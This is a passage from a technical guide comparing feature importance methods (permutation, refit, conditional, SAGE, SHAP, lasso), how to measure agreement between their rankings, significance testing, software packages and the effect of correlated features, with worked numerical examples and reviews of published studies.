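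With 12 features and ten repeats, permutation importance requires 121 predictions per row. Refitting the model without each feature in turn requires 13 fits, including the full model. SAGE with 100 random orderings and 100 draws per coalition requires about 120,000 predictions per row. Sampling saves more computation as features are added, because exact SAGE for 30 features would involve over a billion coalitions, while 100 orderings involve about 3,000. Covert, Lundberg and Lee report that their sampling method is orders of magnitude faster than calculating SAGE from SHAP values row by row.

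*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a default of 500 extra model calls per explained prediction for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME. SHAP's default is trivial to run for a small forest on a laptop, but explaining a thousand predictions from a large language model behind a paid interface would take half a million calls.

### Scoring the loss or the output

A loss-based score needs the true target for each row, but an output-based score such as SHAP does not. The two can differ completely for a bad model. Ewald and colleagues consider a model whose prediction is simply X1, although the target is independent of X1 and both have variance 1. X1 changes the output a lot, so its average absolute SHAP value is 0.80. Its permutation score is zero, because shuffling X1 makes the predictions no worse. Its SAGE value is −1, because the model would have a lower loss if it predicted the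 average target instead.

All three scores are correct. SHAP shows that X1 drives the predictions, permutation shows that its real values are no more useful to the model than random ones, and SAGE shows that using it makes the predictions worse. An auditor who wants to know what a lender's model responds to needs a score like SHAP, even if the model is poor.

The distinction matters less for a good model. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, for the best possible model under squared loss, removing a feature raises the loss by the average squared change in the prediction. Average absolute SHAP values still make the gaps between features smaller, because SHAP doesn't square the contributions. In the example, X1's average absolute SHAP value is twice X3's, while its marginal SAGE value is four times X3's.

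Output scores also depend on what the model returns. Rawal and colleagues point out that if it returns only "yes" or "no", changing a few features may not change the answer. A fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.60 would affect a score based on probabilities but not one based on the answer.

### What zero and non-zero scores show about the data

Any non-zero score gives information about the model. Ewald and colleagues work out when it also gives information about the data, specifically about marginal association (the feature helps prediction on its own) and conditional association (it still helps once the other features are known).

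| Non-zero score | What it shows | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Marginal association | The feature is independent of the others given the target |
| Conditional | Conditional association | None |
| Refit | Conditional association | Both models are the best possible |
| Marginal SAGE, feature added to an empty coalition | Marginal association | The model is the best possible, and the feature is independent of the others |
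| Conditional SAGE | Association given at least one subset of the others | The model is the best possible |

Conditional importance replaces a feature's values with draws from its distribution given the other features. If the feature is independent of the target given the others, the redrawn rows have the same joint distribution as the real ones, so the expected loss of any model stays the same. The only assumption is that the draws come from the exact conditional distribution, which nobody has in practice.

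Permutation importance needs a strong condition. For example, in the earlier model X1 − X2, permutation scores X1 at 2 even though the two features are identical and the target is independent of both. Conditional importance scores X1 at 0 because X2 determines X1 exactly, so every redraw returns the original value. Refit importance is also 0 because a model without X1 can still predict the target's average.

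A zero score is harder to interpret because the model may have missed a real association, or the loss may not reward it. For example, if a feature affects the target's spread but not its average, the best prediction under squared loss ignores that feature, so every perturbation method gives it zero. Ewald and colleagues show that under cross-entropy loss, which scores the whole predicted probability distribution, a zero for the best possible model does rule out the corresponding association. For permutation and the empty-coalition form of marginal SAGE, this conclusion also requires independence between features.

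Under cross-entropy loss, with the best possible model, conditional and refit importance are non-zero for exactly the strongly relevant features. Conditional SAGE is non-zero for every strongly or weakly relevant feature, so it is the score in the table to use for finding all relevant features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider this a fault. They propose as a minimum requirement that a feature should get zero importance if and only if it adds nothing to the others, and conditional SAGE violates this by giving X2 a score of 1.28. But a biologist looking for every gene connected with a trait may want such features to get non-zero scores.

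### The disagreement over marginal SAGE

Reyero Lobo and colleagues also dispute part of the table. Ewald and colleagues link permutation importance and the empty-coalition form of marginal SAGE to marginal association, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that both reflect conditional association, because the best possible model doesn't use a feature that adds nothing to the others. In the running example, both scores are zero for X2 even though it is strongly correlated with Y. The names "marginal" and "conditional" are misleading here. Marginal SAGE gives X2 a score of zero because X2 has no conditional association with Y, while the empty-coalition form of conditional SAGE measures marginal association, or how well X2 alone predicts Y.

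The correction is right about features that add nothing. But the paper also states that marginal SAGE is zero *only* for such features, which its proof doesn't establish and a small example contradicts. Let Y = 2A − B, where A and B have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Adding B to an empty coalition raises the loss from 3 to 4, a gain of −1. Adding B after A lowers the loss from 1 to 0, a gain of 1. B's marginal SAGE value is the average of these two gains, zero, even though refitting without B would raise the loss by 0.75.

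For a least-squares model, a feature's marginal SAGE value equals its coefficient times its covariance with the target. The value is therefore zero for B, which has a coefficient of −1 but no covariance with Y, and for X2, which has covariance with Y but a coefficient of zero. In a linear model, a non-zero marginal SAGE value requires both kinds of association, so neither paper's reading is complete.

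The disagreement over permutation importance is mostly about which model to consider. Ewald and colleagues allow any trained model, while Reyero Lobo and colleagues treat the trained model as an estimate of the best possible one and assume that no feature is an exact function of the others. That assumption excludes the model X1 − X2 when X1 and X2 are identical, but it allows near-copies like those in Ewald and colleagues' simulation, so a trained model's permutation score can include reliance on a feature that the best possible model would not have.

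### The bike-sharing case

Perturbation rankings can also disagree on real data. Ewald and colleagues used a public dataset of daily bike rentals, with 731 days and 12 features. A random forest with default settings had an R² of 0.90 on test data. They ranked its features by permutation and by refitting, using squared loss for both. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 were in the top six on both lists, but in a different order.

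The model was accurate, and the two methods used the same loss, so the disagreement comes from what each one measures. Temperature and season overlap, for instance, so a forest may rely on both but lose little if trained without one of them. Ewald and colleagues conclude that features with non-zero refit scores are conditionally associated with rentals, and that the features at the top of the permutation list may rank high because they share information with others. The first conclusion is a little too strong for a forest trained on two years of data, because it requires the best possible models and scores without estimation error.

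Reyero Lobo and colleagues repeated the analysis with gradient boosting, which builds many small trees in sequence. Permutation and refitting ranked the features differently but identified the same ones as important. Both gave the year a score of zero, while conditional SAGE gave it a positive score, probably because the number of days since the start of 2011 already determines the year. Reyero Lobo and colleagues take the zero as evidence against the claim that permutation rewards features for their associations with others, and they got the same result after adding an artificial useless feature correlated with the real ones. But Ewald and colleagues claim only that permutation *can* do this, which is compatible with a few cases where it doesn't.

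### Held-out data, repeats and significance tests

Before estimating a score, the analyst should decide whether it will describe one trained model, a training algorithm, or the process that generated the data. For one trained model, a single test set is enough. For an algorithm, the analyst has to train and score models with it on many splits of the data. For the data-generating process, the usual approach is similar but uses the most accurate model available, often a combination of several model types.

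In all three cases the scores should come from held-out rows. Ewald and colleagues cite work in which features of random noise appeared important when scored on the training rows. If there are too few rows to set some aside, cross-validation allows every row to be used to test a model that wasn't trained on it.

Repeating the shuffle reduces only the randomness from the shuffling itself. Burk and colleagues use ten repeats in their first example and 50 in their benchmark, but more repeats would not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of training and test rows.

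Intervals that account for training uncertainty require several splits. Models trained on overlapping rows are not independent, so the ordinary formula makes the interval too narrow. Nadeau and Bengio's correction replaces the usual factor of 1/K, for K splits, with 1/K plus the ratio of test rows to training rows. With 15 splits and two-thirds of the rows used for training, the corrected interval is about 2.9 times as wide as the uncorrected one. Burk and colleagues describe its coverage as better but still imperfect.

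Which test to use depends on the score:

- For **permutation importance**, the corrected interval supports a t-test. But Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid test that a permutation score is zero, and they cite evidence that a plain t-test produces too many false positives when features are highly correlated.
- For **conditional importance**, the conditional predictive impact test compares each row's loss with real and with redrawn values.
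- For **refit importance**, a sign test or Wilcoxon test compares the two models' losses row by row. A later method also splits the data further to get valid intervals, but in Reyero Lobo and colleagues' experiments its scores varied so much that it made far fewer discoveries.
- For **SAGE**, the intervals in the original method reflect sampling error in the estimate, and Burk and colleagues leave them out of their package's inference tools because their coverage is unclear.

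Burk and colleagues' results show why a small p-value needs careful interpretation. X2 had a p-value of 0.004 in the corrected permutation test with gradient boosting, but 0.11 in the conditional test with a random forest. These results are compatible because a model may rely on X2 even if X2 adds no information beyond X1.

The refit test on a random forest gave X4, which is pure noise, a p-value of about 10⁻³³, even after correction for multiple tests. The difference in loss was tiny, but well over a thousand test rows were enough to detect it. A likely cause is the software's default number of features to consider at each split, which is the square root of the total, rounded down. That is two for four features and one for three, so deleting any column changes how the forest trains. The test correctly found that the two models differed, but this difference is not evidence that X4 matters.

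Testing many features also produces false positives. With 12 useless features and independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 46%. Burk and colleagues suggest using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in exploratory work, to control the share of false discoveries, and the Bonferroni–Holm procedure in confirmatory work, to control the chance of any false positive.

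### Software

Most packages offer permutation importance for a model that the user has already trained. The table draws on the comparison by Burk and colleagues.

| Package | Language | Scores | Intervals or tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| xplainfi | R | Permutation, conditional, refit, both forms of SAGE | Yes |
| vimp | R | Refit, and a Shapley score based on refitting | Yes |
| vip, flashlight | R | Permutation, average absolute SHAP | No |
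| iml, DALEX, hstats | R | Permutation | No |
| fippy | Python | Permutation, conditional, both forms of SAGE | For trained models |
| sage | Python | Marginal SAGE; conditional only with an extra model | No |
| scikit-learn | Python | Permutation | No |

Two packages can give different scores for the same method. On the bike-sharing data, Burk and colleagues found that implementations of permutation importance agreed closely, but xplainfi and fippy gave different conditional importance scores to the year and working-day features. Both packages used a Gaussian sampler on categories coded as numbers, so they could replace a yes-or-no value with something like 0.4. They attribute the difference to small variations in how the packages implement that sampler, combined with its poor fit to categorical data. An analyst with categorical features should choose a sampler designed for them and report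 it alongside the ranking.

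## How to measure whether two rankings agree

Two rankings can agree on which features are at the top, on their order, or on roughly how many features the importance is spread over. A sparse ranking and a perturbation-based ranking can agree on one of these and differ on the others.

The raw scores are little help because they come in different units. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work, and 24 said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. Instead, 21 of the 25 looked at which features came top, 19 at the direction of each feature's effect, 18 at the order of the top features, and 16 at the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score.

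The two rankings also have to describe the same thing. *GRANITE* (2026), which introduces a method for finding regions of the data where explanations agree, counts two explanations as disagreeing only if they explain the same behaviour and score the same kind of unit, such as single features. Under this definition, a LIME list for one applicant and a permutation ranking for the whole model do not disagree, even if software computes a low agreement score for them.

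The measures below use one example, in which a sparse method and a perturbation method score the same eight features.

| Feature | Sparse score | Perturbation score | Perturbation rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 |
| X3 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 2 |
| X4 | 0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| X5 | 0 | 0.24 | 4 |
| X6 | 0 | 0.22 | 5 |
| X7 | 0 | 0.20 | 6 |
| X8 | 0 | 0.18 | 7 |

### Are the same features on top?

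Top-k overlap is the share of features that two top-k lists have in common. The sparse top three are X1, X2 and X3, and the perturbation top three are X1, X3 and X4, so the overlap is 2/3. Two random rankings of p features have an average overlap of k/p, which is 3/8 here. Of the 56 possible top-three lists, 16 share at least two features with the sparse one, so a random list would have an overlap at least this high 29% of the time.

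k should not exceed the number of features the sparse method kept. At k = 5, the analyst would have to add two of the five zero-scored features to the sparse list. Adding X4 and X5 gives an overlap of 4/5, while adding X7 and X8 gives 2/5, and the choice is arbitrary because all five features are tied at zero.

Krishna and colleagues define stricter versions. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. In the example, only X1 does, so rank agreement is 1/3, compared with 1/8 expected by chance. In a softer version, a shared feature whose positions differ by d contributes 1 − d/k instead of 1. X3's positions differ by one, so the score rises to 0.56.

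Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if both methods give its effect the same direction. It works for two local explanations such as LIME and SHAP, but not for permutation importance, which has no direction. A negative permutation score means that shuffling the feature happened to make the predictions more accurate, not that the feature lowers the predicted value.

### Are the features in the same order?

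Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. Kendall's coefficient, tau, compares the features two at a time. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

**tau = (C − D) / number of pairs**

Both coefficients are 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and zero on average for random ones.

Sparse rankings cause trouble here because most of their features tie at zero. The eight features form 28 pairs. Twelve are in the same order in both rankings, six are in opposite orders, and the other ten tie in the sparse ranking. A common variant, tau-b, adjusts the denominator for ties:

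**tau-b = (C − D) / √(pairs not tied in ranking 1 × pairs not tied in ranking 2)**

This gives a tau-b of 6/√(18 × 28), or 0.27. Even if all 18 untied pairs were in the same order, tau-b would be only 0.80, because it can't reach 1 when one ranking has ties and the other has none.

Many analysts never see this problem because they sort the features first, which forces the tied features into some order. If that order matches the perturbation ranking, tau is 16/28, or 0.57. If it reverses that ranking, tau is −4/28, or −0.14. Software often breaks ties by column position, so in this example reordering the columns could turn moderate agreement into slight disagreement. Spearman's coefficient has the same weakness. It is 0.30 if the tied features share their average rank, but ranges from 0.02 to 0.50 depending on how the analyst breaks the ties.

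Pairwise rank agreement, another of Krishna and colleagues' measures, is the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both rankings. Their formula tests whether the first feature of each pair is more important than the second, and it treats a tie as "not more important". The score therefore depends on how the analyst numbers the features. It is 12/28, or 0.43, with the numbering in the table and 22/28, or 0.79, with the numbering reversed.

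Leaving out the ties and splitting the 18 remaining pairs by type is more informative. Three are pairs of features that the sparse method kept, and the perturbation ranking orders two of these pairs the same way. The other 15 pair a kept feature with a dropped one, and the perturbation ranking puts the kept feature higher in 10. All five exceptions involve X2, which is second in the sparse ranking and last in the perturbation ranking. The tau-b of 0.27 alone does not show that one feature causes nearly all the disagreement.

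Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list. It was developed for comparing search results, where the first few matter most. If A(d) is the overlap between the top d features of each list, then

**rank-biased overlap = (1 − q) × [A(1) + q·A(2) + q²·A(3) + …]**

The analyst chooses q between 0 and 1, and a smaller value puts more weight on the first few places. In the example, A(1) is 1, A(2) is 1/2 and A(3) is 2/3. With q = 0.5, and counting the overlap as complete beyond depth eight, the total is between 0.78 and 0.81, depending on how the ties are broken. The ties matter little because they start at fourth place, where the weights are small.

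The choice of q still matters. Random rankings of eight features would score 0.25 on average with q = 0.5, but 0.71 with q = 0.9, because any two orderings of the same eight features must overlap completely by the end. The example scores between 0.82 and 0.88 with q = 0.9, which is higher than its score with q = 0.5 but a much smaller improvement on chance.

### Is importance equally concentrated?

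Two rankings can have the same order even if one gives nearly all the importance to a single feature and the other spreads it evenly. The effective number of features measures this:

**effective number = (sum of scores)² / sum of squared scores**

If k features have equal scores and the rest have zero, the effective number is k. In the example, it is 1.5²/1.01 ≈ 2.2 for the sparse scores and 1.72²/0.4118 ≈ 7.2 for the perturbation scores. Negative scores would distort the result, so the analyst should set them to zero first.

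The comparison is fair only if both sets of scores are on the same scale, and permutation scores in a linear model are on the scale of squared coefficients. If the sparse scores in the example are lasso coefficients, squaring them lowers their effective number from 2.2 to 1.5 without any change in the model. The analyst can square the coefficients or take the square roots of the permutation scores, which raises the permutation scores' effective number from 7.2 to 7.7. The conclusion here is the same on both scales because the gap is large, but a gap between 2.2 and 1.5 could come entirely from the choice of scale.

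### How much agreement would chance produce?

A high overlap may mean only that k is large compared with the number of features. *Ensemble learning approach with explainable AI for improved heart disease prediction* reports a top-10 overlap of 0.79 between one model's rankings on different parts of a heart disease dataset. The standard version of that dataset has 13 features. If the study used those 13, any two top-10 lists would share at least seven features, and random lists would have an average overlap of 0.77. Kendall's tau-b for the same rankings was 0.74, far above chance, so the rankings did agree, but the overlap of 0.79 would not be evidence of that.

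The bike-sharing rankings from Ewald and colleagues have a similar problem. Permutation and refitting shared four of their top six features, but with 12 features in total, two random rankings would share three on average and four or more 28% of the time.

To test whether agreement in order could be due to chance, the analyst can shuffle one ranking many times and count how often the coefficient is at least as high as the real one. In the eight-feature example, a random perturbation ranking would produce a tau-b of at least 0.27 about 25% of the time. The agreement would have less than a 5% chance of arising randomly only if no more than two of the 18 untied pairs were in opposite orders.

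This calculation treats the scores as exact. To allow for sampling error, an analyst can resample the held-out rows, recompute the scores and the agreement measure each time, and report the spread. The spread does not show how much either ranking would change after retraining.

### Are the top positions statistically secure?

Two rankings may also differ because the scores behind one of them are too noisy to show which features rank highest. Suppose each perturbation score in the example has a standard error of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 0.014. X1 leads X3 by 0.02, or 1.4 standard errors, so X3 might be first. X4 leads X5 for third place by 0.01, or 0.7 standard errors. The top-three overlap of 2/3 therefore depends partly on an uncertain third place, although replacing X4 with X5 would not change the overlap.

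Goldwasser and Hooker give a formal test for this. An ordinary test of the leader against the runner-up ignores the fact that the analyst picked those two features because of their scores. Their test corrects for this by conditioning on the leader having come first. When the runner-up is the most serious rival, the test reduces to a simple rule at the 5% level: the lead must exceed 1.96 standard errors of the difference. They apply it in two ways:

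- To verify the **order**, the analyst tests the first feature against all those below it, then the second against all those below it, and stops at the first failure. The positions verified before that point are all correct with at least 95% probability.
- To verify the **top-K set**, the analyst fixes K in advance and tests every feature in the set against every feature outside it. The order within the set doesn't matter.

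Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so verifying X1's lead would take about twice as many samples, and verifying that X4 belongs in the top three would take nearly eight times as many.

Goldwasser and Hooker tested both procedures on Shapley values for neural networks trained on five datasets. They explained each of 30 inputs per dataset 50 times and treated the most common ranking as correct. At every setting, the share of runs with a wrongly verified ranking stayed within the chosen error rate. But the procedures often verified few positions. On the German Credit data, which have 20 features, they failed to verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at the 5% level, and the median number of verified positions was one.

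An analyst who needs a secure top K can keep sampling until the test passes, but repeated testing raises the chance of a false pass. Goldwasser and Hooker propose two solutions. The first uses a stricter test that stays valid whenever the analyst stops. The second discards the samples for any pair of features it fails to separate and draws a larger batch for that pair. The first often failed to verify the order of the top five features within its sampling budget, while the second controlled its error rate in every setting and was generally more efficient.

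These tests assume that the scores are unbiased, approximately normal and independent. Scores computed from the same samples are somewhat correlated, but in the experiments this made the tests conservative rather than unreliable. Shrinkage makes lasso coefficients violate these assumptions, so an analyst can use the tests to check whether the top three features in the perturbation ranking are stable, but should not apply them directly to the lasso ranking.

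### Measurements across explanation methods

Few published measurements compare a sparse ranking with a perturbation ranking. The best-known study, by Krishna and colleagues, mostly compares methods that score every feature. It covers six local methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, and four that use the gradient, or how fast the model's output changes as a feature changes. Its datasets were:

- COMPAS, with seven features describing 4,937 criminal defendants.
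- German Credit, with 20 features describing 1,000 loan applicants.
- AG News, with 127,600 sentences from news articles.
- ImageNet photographs, with segmented images from another collection for the explanations.

For the two tabular datasets, Krishna and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees. They used one neural network for text and another for images.

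On COMPAS, the methods agreed more on which features were in the top five than on their order. Much of this difference arises because there are only seven features, so any two sets of five overlap by at least 3/5, and random sets overlap by 5/7 on average. The rank correlations are better evidence of disagreement. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations on multiple defendants.

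For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in news sentences had the same position in both lists. Krishna and colleagues describe this as severe disagreement, but requiring exact positions in a list that long makes even fairly similar rankings look very different. The top 11 words were a quarter of the average sentence, or about 44 words in total, so random rankings would match on only about 2% of positions.

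Agreement was much higher on images. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a top-feature overlap of 0.95 when the features were whole segments of the image. Two of the gradient methods, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Because the methods differed as well as the features, these figures don't isolate the effect of using larger features.

An appendix adds L2X, the study's only clearly sparse method, which trains a second network to select a few features. On COMPAS, measures of how the top features are ordered showed that L2X agreed least with the other methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. This result is the closest to a comparison of sparse and perturbation rankings, but it comes from one dataset, and a top five out of seven features is hardly sparse.

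Krishna and colleagues then showed another 25 people, from universities and companies, pairs of explanations for the neural network's predictions on COMPAS. Participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases, even though the appendix says the examples were the defendants for whom each pair of methods had the highest rank correlation. When they saw Kernel SHAP disagree with another method, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time. Participants often gave reasons that had little to do with the explanation itself, such as a method's theory or how recent its paper was.

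Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. The study's headline figure, that 86% used ad hoc heuristics or were unsure, therefore represents 12 of 14 people. Krishna and colleagues recruited interviewees through explainable machine learning groups at three companies, so the finding that 84% of them often encountered disagreements also comes from a select group.

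### Measurements on health data

*Explaining patient-level prediction models using permutation feature importance and SHAP* (Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to comparing a sparse ranking with a perturbation ranking. The researchers used records of 289,082 Dutch patients aged 60 or over who had visited a general practitioner, and predicted which of them would die within 90 days. They selected 50 features with a lasso, retrained the model on those alone, and ranked them by coefficient, permutation importance and SHAP.

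| Rankings compared | Shared features in the top five |
|---|---|
| Coefficients and permutation | 3 |
| Coefficients and SHAP | 3 |
| Permutation and SHAP | 2 |

Two random top-five lists from 50 features would share 0.5 features on average, and would share three or more only about once in 200 times. The 3/5 overlap between the coefficient and permutation rankings is therefore well above chance, although slightly lower than the 2/3 in the eight-feature example. The rankings differed widely further down. Use of the cancer drug goserelin ranked 45th by coefficient, 27th by permutation and fourth by SHAP.

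All three rankings describe the same model, so differences between models cannot explain these gaps. The choice of loss may explain some of them. Markus and colleagues measured permutation importance as the fall in accuracy, but only 1.9% of the patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be 98.1% accurate. Shuffling a feature could change many patients' estimated risks while hardly changing accuracy. The study also ranks only the features that the lasso kept, so it avoids the tie at zero but cannot show how permutation would rank the features that the lasso dropped.

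In *Understanding the Size of the Feature Importance Disagreement Problem in Real-World Data*, the same group (Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues) extended this work to refit importance. They modified two datasets from the Dutch records and two public ones to measure how different kinds of data complexity affect the disagreement. Permutation, Shapley values and refitting are all perturbation methods in the broad sense, so they measured disagreement within that family.

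Other medical studies have found both high and low agreement. In *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy*, the standardised coefficients of a logistic regression had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with SHAP scores for a random forest and 0.77 with those for gradient-boosted trees. All three rankings had the same top six features. The correlation between the coefficients and SHAP scores for the logistic regression itself was only 0.85. One possible reason is that average absolute SHAP values give less weight to rare features than standardised coefficients do. If two yes-or-no features have equal standardised coefficients, but one is present in 5% of patients and the other in 50%, the rarer one has less than half the average absolute SHAP value of the other on the log-odds scale. The coefficient ranking was not sparse, so no large tie at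 zero lowered the agreement.

*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* found much less agreement between rankings of 12 features. The Spearman correlation was 0.15 between permutation and LIME, 0.24 between SHAP and LIME, and −0.46 between SHAP and permutation. None was statistically significant at the 5% level, which with 12 features requires a correlation above 0.58 in absolute value. An approximate 95% interval for the correlation between permutation and LIME runs from −0.5 to 0.7, so it is compatible with substantial agreement or none. Two of the published p-values must also be wrong. The paper gives 0.74 for the correlation of 0.24 and 0.35 for the correlation of 0.15, but with the same number of features the stronger correlation should have the smaller p-value. The correct values are about 0.45 and 0.64, respectively.

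*Ambulatory Risk Models for the Long-Term Prevention of Sepsis* is better suited to the question because it scores features by the coefficients of a lasso-type logistic regression as well as by permutation and SHAP. To measure agreement with such a design, an analyst would need to keep the zero coefficients in the comparison and compute permutation importance for a dense model instead of the sparse one.

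### Measurements across models

The same method may also rank features differently for a dense model and a sparse one. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares SHAP explanations from pairs of models that make the same prediction. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of pairs differed in at least one of their top three features, and 8.0% shared none. Among pairs of one tree-based and one linear model, 87.6% differed in at least one of the three.

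The first figure overstates the disagreement, because two top-three lists count as different even if they share two features. With ten features, two random lists would differ 99% of the time and share nothing 29% of the time. This is only a rough baseline because the datasets vary in size, but it suggests that the models agreed more than chance would predict, though they rarely gave the same top three. An analyst comparing a lasso's coefficients with a forest's permutation scores can compute the same importance measure for both models to see how much of the disagreement comes from the change of model.

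## How redundant features pull the rankings apart

Redundant features can make rankings disagree even between two sparse methods or two perturbation methods. In the example below, one method of each kind ranks a redundant pair of features first, while another of each kind ranks one member of the pair last.

### One example through every method

Let Y = X1 + X2 + 0.6·X3 plus independent noise. The features are jointly normal, each with variance 1. X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, and X3 is independent of both. The best possible model is X1 + X2 + 0.6·X3. Its predictions have a variance of 4.16, of which 3.8 comes from X1 and X2 together (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9) and 0.36 comes from X3.

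The permutation formula, 2 × b² × variance, gives scores of 2 for X1, 2 for X2 and 0.72 for X3.

For refit importance, split X1 into the part that X2 predicts, 0.9·X2, and a remainder with variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If the analyst removes X1 and retrains, the coefficient on X2 rises from 1 to 1.9, which recovers the predictable part. Only the remainder is lost. So for any linear model with linear dependence between the features,

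**refit importance of j = b² × the variance of feature j that the other features don't explain**

X1 and X2 each have a refit score of 0.19 and, as before, a conditional score twice as large, 0.38. The other features don't predict X3, so its scores stay at 0.36 and 0.72. X3 therefore ranks first on both of these scores but last on permutation. It overtakes X1 and X2 on the refit and conditional scores once the correlation between them exceeds 0.8, because at 0.8 their refit scores are 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, the same as X3's.

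| Method | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2 | 2 | 0.72 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Refit | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| SAGE, marginal or conditional | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.36 |
| Average absolute SHAP (marginal) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Lasso coefficient, λ = 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Best pair, keeping X1 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.6 |

The sparse rankings in the last two rows disagree. The best pair is X3 with either X1 or X2, because leaving out one of the correlated features loses 0.19 of the signal, while leaving out X3 loses 0.36. The lasso at λ = 1 instead keeps X1 and X2 and drops X3. X1 and X2 each have a covariance of 1.9 with Y, so both enter the path when λ falls to 1.9, while X3, whose least-squares coefficient is 0.6, enters only when λ falls to 0.6. At λ = 1, X1 and X2 have equal coefficients, b, that satisfy b + 0.9b = 1.9 − 1, so b is 0.9/1.9 = 0.47.

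The lasso is often said to keep only one feature from a correlated set. Gregorutti and colleagues cite earlier work in which it chose that feature more or less at random. In this example it keeps both X1 and X2 because their coefficients in the true model are equal. If those coefficients were 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 1, the lasso at λ = 1 would give X1 a coefficient of 0.95 and X2 a coefficient of zero, even though X2 would still contribute to Y.

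Forward stepwise selection gives another order. It starts with X1 or X2, which explains 3.61 alone, then adds X3, and adds the other correlated feature last. The feature it picks first ties for last place under refitting, because stepwise selection begins by measuring what a feature such as X1 adds to an empty model, while refitting measures what X1 adds to a model that already has X2.

### Why a whole group can score almost nothing

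As with exact copies, each feature can replace the other, so the refit scores of X1 and X2 leave out the signal the two features share. The scores add up to 0.38, but removing both features raises the loss by 3.8.

The gap widens as the group grows. Suppose the target is the average of ten features, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with each of the others. Removing any one of them and refitting raises the loss by about 0.001, and removing all ten raises it by 0.91. An analyst who looked only at the individual scores could conclude that no feature was important.

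Such small scores are also hard to tell from zero in a finite sample. In *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023) say that high correlations cancel the conditional importance of individual variables, which makes the results unreliable when there are many features. They report that testing groups of features recovers some of the lost statistical power.

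Two features can be redundant without being correlated. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) gives the example of a feature U with a symmetric distribution and a second feature equal to U². The two are uncorrelated, but U determines U². If the target depends only on U², refit importance is zero for both features, because a model refit without U² can compute it from U, and removing U leaves U² available.

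### Does correlation raise or lower permutation importance?

Two well-known papers seem to conflict on how correlation affects permutation importance. Gregorutti and colleagues prove that permutation importance falls as two features become more correlated. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) finds that permutation overstates the importance of correlated features.

Most of the conflict comes from what each paper holds fixed. Start from a version of the three-feature example in which X1 and X2 are uncorrelated. Each has a coefficient of 1, a covariance of 1 with Y, and a permutation score of 2. There are two ways to raise their correlation to 0.9:

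- Keep the **coefficients** at 1, as Hooker and Mentch do. The covariances with Y rise to 1.9, and the permutation scores of the true model stay at 2.
- Keep the **covariances with Y** at 1, as Gregorutti and colleagues do. The coefficients fall to 1/1.9 = 0.53, because the two features now share the work of predicting Y, and the permutation scores fall to 0.55.

In the second case, X1 and X2 rank below X3, which scores 0.72 although its covariance with Y is only 0.6. Both cases follow from the same formula, but they compare different hypothetical datasets, so neither shows whether a score computed on one real dataset is too high.

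For p features that all have covariance τ with the target and correlation c with one another, Gregorutti and colleagues derive

**permutation importance of each = 2 × (τ / (1 − c + p·c))²**

With τ = 0.7 and c = 0.5, each feature scores 0.44 in a group of two and 0.03 in a group of ten. Permutation importance can therefore shrink in a large redundant group much as refit importance does, if training spreads the coefficients over the group. In the paper's simulations, average scores from random forests followed this formula closely.

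Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If two features each have a covariance of 0.3 with the target and a correlation of −0.8 with each other, each has a coefficient of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and a permutation score of 4.5, compared with a score of 0.18 if they were uncorrelated. The features complement each other, so accurate prediction requires both.

Gregorutti and colleagues recommend recursive feature elimination, which turns a permutation ranking into a sparse one. The analyst trains a model, removes the feature with the lowest permutation score, and repeats both steps with the remaining features. In their illustration, two features have a covariance of 0.7 with the target and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, while four independent features each have a covariance of 0.6 with the target. The formula gives the correlated features permutation scores of 0.27 each and the independent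 ones 0.72. Once the procedure removes one of the correlated pair, the other's score rises to 0.98, which moves it from fifth in the initial ranking to first.

However, the procedure doesn't always find the best small set. In the three-feature example, it would remove X3 first because X3 has the lowest permutation score, which leaves X1 and X2, the worst of the three pairs. Removing the feature with the lowest refit score would leave the best pair.

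### Extrapolation in flexible models

The rest of the conflict comes from the type of model. Hooker and Mentch simulated ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The first five had coefficients of 1, and the others had 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1. The features were independent except for X1 and X2, whose correlation was either 0 or 0.9. They trained linear models, random forests and small neural networks on 2,000 rows and averaged the permutation ranks over repeated simulations.

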